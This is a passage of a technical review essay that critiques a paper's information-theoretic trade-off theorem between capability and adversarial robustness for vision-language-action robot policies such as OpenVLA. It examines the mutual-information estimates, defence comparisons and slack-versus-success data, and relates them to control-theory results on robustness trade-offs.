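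The zero in the example is typical of attacks that depend on the image. If the clean action can be inferred exactly from the perturbation, I(A; δ) equals H(A). Since I(A; A′) cannot exceed H(A), no policy can then have robustness above zero. Optimised perturbations of real images probably come close to this case, because the attacker calculates each one from a particular image and the policy's response to it.

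The subtraction doesn't serve its purpose either. A policy that copies the perturbation would copy it into the attacked action A′, but the subtracted term involves the clean action A, which the policy computes from an unperturbed image. Tai tried to show the term's value with a policy that mixes random perturbations into its clean actions. This violates the theorem's assumption that A depends only on the clean image.

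### The estimates on OpenVLA

Tai checked the inequality in 308 cases, 252 using linear policies with artificial Gaussian data and 56 using OpenVLA on LIBERO, and found no violations. Since a proved inequality cannot fail, these checks test the estimates that go into it.

The OpenVLA estimates show that the bound is very loose. For pixel perturbations between 2/255 and 16/255, capability and robustness added up to between 3.6 and 10.6 nats, while the average budget was between 2,914 and 5,996 nats. A budget that large adds no restriction, because the output format alone limits the sum to about 66 nats. The expert's actions have an entropy of at most 27.4 nats on any suite, and seven tokens carry at most 38.8.

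Tai acknowledges the looseness and offers a tighter version for policies with a given visual encoder. It replaces I(X; X′) with the mutual information between the encoder's vectors for the clean and attacked images. Over four suites and four attack strengths, Tai's estimates ranged from 39 to 227 nats, 28 to 68 times smaller than at the pixel level. At an attack strength of 8/255, the budget was between 86 and 142 nats, and capability took up 5% to 9% of it. Tai regards this as the point where the bound begins to constrain performance. But the smallest encoder estimate, 38.9 nats, still exceeds the 38.8 nats that seven tokens can carry, so this version doesn't rule out anything new either.

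These estimates come from a standard formula for noisy channels:

information ≤ sum over directions of ½ × log(1 + image variance ÷ attack variance)

The formula treats the attack as random noise independent of the image. An optimised attack is not, and it may preserve far more information, as the 0.5 shift in the example does. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by up to epsilon can also leave the image unchanged, which preserves all the information. The true budget may therefore be larger still. It can also depend on the policy, because the attacker tailors the perturbation to that policy, although Tai describes the pixel-level budget as the same for every policy.

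The estimates of capability and robustness are uncertain too. A neural network trained to estimate mutual information gave 0.02 to 0.38 nats for OpenVLA's capability. Sorting each component of the action into 256 bins and counting how often each pair of bins occurred together gave 2.68 to 9.04 nats. With 5,000 samples spread over 65,536 possible pairs, chance alone can create apparent information, so the binned estimates may be well above the true values.

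For robustness, the neural estimator gave a negative value, which is impossible for information, so Tai switched to counting with 16 bins. This gave 1.37 nats on Spatial at 8/255. But in an appendix, Tai reran the other estimators at the same setting on up to 2,000 samples and concluded that the true value was near zero.

The experiments do not really measure the subtracted term, I(A; δ). Tai estimated it from a single number, the largest change that the perturbation makes to any pixel. An optimised attack nearly always uses its full allowance, so this number is almost the same for every image and carries almost no information about the action. All 48 estimates were within 0.00003 nats of zero. In the sign-policy example, the size of the shift is always 0.5, so the same method would give zero instead of the correct 0.69 nats. As Tai notes, subtracting too little makes the test of the inequality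 stricter, so the checks remain valid. But Tai also infers from the near-zero estimates that the term is small for real policies, and the estimates are no evidence for that.

### Defences measured in nats

Tai compared four defences on the Spatial suite: three image filters and an adversarially trained OpenVLA. The training lasted 5,000 steps, used perturbations of up to 8/255, and changed only small add-on matrices in the last four layers of the language model.

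| Defence | Capability | Robustness | Attack variance in the encoder | Encoder information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 1.37 | 0.556 | 87.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 7.54 | 1.26 | 0.161 | 155.6 |
| Slight blur | 7.54 | 1.22 | 0.239 | 121.6 |
| 8 shades per colour channel | 7.54 | 1.25 | 0.346 | 101.4 |
| Adversarial training | 7.54 | 0.16 | – | 86.5 |

*OpenVLA on Spatial under perturbations of up to 8/255, from Tai. Capability, robustness and encoder information are in nats.*

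Capability is 7.54 for every defence, including the one that changed the policy's weights. Tai seems to have reused the undefended policy's figure. Tai also describes the filters as processing only attacked images, but a filter on a real robot would have to process clean ones too. The comparison therefore cannot test the trade-off, because it does not measure how much any of these defences reduces capability on clean inputs.

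The robustness column does not fit a trade-off either. After adversarial training, robustness was 88% lower at the attack strength used in training, and it was between 0.08 and 0.21 nats at all four strengths. The training should have raised robustness, perhaps while lowering capability.

One possible reason is that the trained policy's actions varied less from image to image, which lowers mutual information even if attacks change the actions less. Another is that training damaged the policy. Its final loss on clean images was 3.8 nats, and if that is an average per token, the policy typically gave the correct token a probability of only about 2%. Without task success rates for the trained policy, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

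None of the filters raised robustness at 8/255, but all three raised it by 0.10 to 0.16 nats at 2/255. (Tai's text gives a gain of 0.4 nats for JPEG compression at that strength, but the table it cites shows 0.10.) The attack variance is easier to interpret. JPEG compression removed 71% of the disturbance that reached the encoder, the blur 57%, and the reduction to 8 shades 38%. This is a plausible sign that the filters weaken pixel perturbations, though Tai did not test them on whole tasks.

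The more of the disturbance a filter removes, the higher the encoder information, because the formula divides by the attack variance. Tai proposes using the size of the shift in this estimate to identify where a defence acts. A filter should shift it a lot, and a change to the language model should barely shift it. In 11 of 12 combinations of suite and attack strength, JPEG compression produced the largest shift, followed by the blur and then the reduction in shades. But the shifts from filters and from language-model changes overlap in size. Adversarial training of the language model shifted the estimate by up to 8.7%, while the blur at 2/255 and the reduced shades at 4/255 shifted it by about 4.5%. Tai did not test the method on defences that retrain the encoder, which include most patch defences for VLAs.

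### Slack and task success

Tai recommends that researchers report the slack, and describes policies with a slack near zero as the best possible. To relate the slack to task success, Tai ran the undefended OpenVLA on Spatial six times at each of four attack strengths.

| Attack limit | Encoder slack | Measured robustness | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 206.3 | 1.26 | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 152.2 | 1.35 | 4 of 6 |
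| 8/255 | 105.0 | 1.37 | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 76.1 | 1.46 | 0 of 6 |

*Slack and robustness in nats, from Tai.*

Both measures improve as the robot fails more often. Under the strongest attack, where every run fails, robustness is highest and slack is lowest.

A second comparison, over all four suites, seems to show the opposite. Clean runs had 16 to 23 nats of slack and attacked runs had 78 to 138, so lower slack went with higher success. The correlation between slack and success was −0.84, compared with +0.96 across the four attack strengths on Spatial. Tai says the correlation reverses because slack has a different meaning in each comparison.

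A simpler explanation is that the clean figures leave out part of the budget, the information between the clean and attacked images. On Spatial, the expert's entropy minus capability and robustness is 26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 = 17.9 nats, which is the slack Tai lists. The figures for the other three suites follow in the same way. This calculation sets the information between the two images to zero, but without an attack the images are identical and that information is at its greatest. Slack on Spatial rises as the attack weakens, so the clean slack should be above 206 nats. With that correction, the negative correlation would probably turn positive.

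Six runs are too few to show much about any single condition, but the four suites together show that the attack works. The policy succeeded in 19 of 24 clean runs and 4 of 24 attacked runs. However, this comparison does not depend on the values in the slack column.

### What a trade-off theorem would have to show

Tai's theorem seems to have drawn no published reply so far, though *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites the paper. A theorem that settled the question would have to limit clean and attacked success jointly. For a required success rate r under the worst permitted attack, define

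unavoidable clean cost = best clean success of any policy − best clean success of any policy that reaches r under attack

The theorem would have to show that this difference is above zero for realistic tasks, and preferably how large it is. Tsipras and colleagues did so for one artificial classification task. Control research has produced similar results, mostly for systems much simpler than a VLA.

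Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, studied a vehicle that estimates its position from camera measurements. Its estimator corrects each prediction by a fixed fraction K of the difference between the measurement and the prediction. They proved that among such estimators, allowing more error under normal conditions always lowers the minimum achievable sensitivity to a change in the camera's noise, so the most robust estimator at a given accuracy can be made more robust only by giving up some accuracy.

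In the simplest case, the position varies at random with a variance of 1 and the estimate is K times the measurement. If the noise has variance R, then

average squared error = (1 − K)² + K² × R

sensitivity to R = K²

Under normal conditions, where the noise variance R is 1, the best choice is K = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.25. Lowering K to 0.25 raises the error to 0.625 but reduces the sensitivity to 0.0625. If R then rises to 4, the error is 0.81 with K = 0.25 and 1.25 with K = 0.5.

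The trade-off is unavoidable here, but the increase in normal error can be very small. Lowering K from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces the sensitivity by 19% and raises the normal error by only 1%. A proof that robustness worsens normal performance would therefore not imply that the loss is measurable in 500 robot runs. The result also covers only linear estimators and changes in the average amount of noise. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that such changes differ from an attack that uses the worst perturbation for each image.

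*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes such an attacker. It compares the best linear controller for random disturbances with the best one for a mixture of random and adversarial disturbances, and derives upper and lower bounds on how much worse the robust controller does when there is no adversary. Both bounds shrink roughly with the fourth power of γ, a setting that penalises the adversary for large disturbances, so once γ is large, doubling it makes the bounds about 16 times smaller.

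The performance lost on clean inputs also depends on the machine. The upper bound on this loss is small if the controls can easily influence every part of the system, while the lower bound is large if disturbances strongly affect the system under its ordinary controller. The main bounds assume that the controller knows the system's exact state, but similar bounds hold for estimating the state from disturbed measurements. Nobody has derived the equivalent quantities for a robot arm run by a neural network with billions of parameters.

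By contrast, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies policies that choose from a finite set of actions while an attacker slightly alters their observations. If no permitted change makes one situation look like another that requires a different action, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy, so robustness need not reduce performance on clean inputs. The sign policy meets this condition under the 0.5 shift.

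Li and colleagues argue that situations which violate the condition are rare in complex tasks. But for a robot, those rare situations may matter most, such as the moment when the gripper is almost close enough to grasp. Many VLAs also output continuous movements, so the best action changes slightly with every change in an object's position. A patch can also hide the object altogether.

They also explain why trained policies are fragile even where a perfect one would not be. Ordinary training keeps the average error in the policy's estimates small, but the error can still be large in narrow regions close to almost every situation, and an attacker only has to push the observation into one of them. In their example, training to minimise the largest error avoids this, which suggests that the fragility comes from the training objective. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning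 with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to a wider range of training methods.

Information theory can also produce limits in units of task success. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, asked how well any policy could do with a given sensor. Let q be the best success rate without the sensor. For a single decision, no policy can exceed the largest p for which

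p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ I(observation; state)

Suppose a bowl is on the left or the right with equal probability, so that q is 50%, and an attack leaves only 0.1 nats of information about which side it is on. The success rate under attack is at most 72%, no matter how the developers train the policy. With 0.69 nats or more, the limit is 100%, so the thousands of nats in Tai's pixel-level budget would not restrict success. Majumdar and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps.

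A limit of this kind restricts success under attack but not clean success. Two other papers also measure robustness by task performance. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) defines it as the largest change in a robot's observations that keeps the loss of task value within a set threshold. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) bounds how much worse a policy performs when the observations or the model change. Both analyse a given policy under changed conditions, so neither shows how much clean performance a developer must give up to make a policy more robust.

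The missing quantity for a VLA is how often an attacker can create a conflict between two scenes that need different actions. Researchers could start by estimating it in simulation, by placing a patch in one scene and searching the clean images of other scenes for a match.
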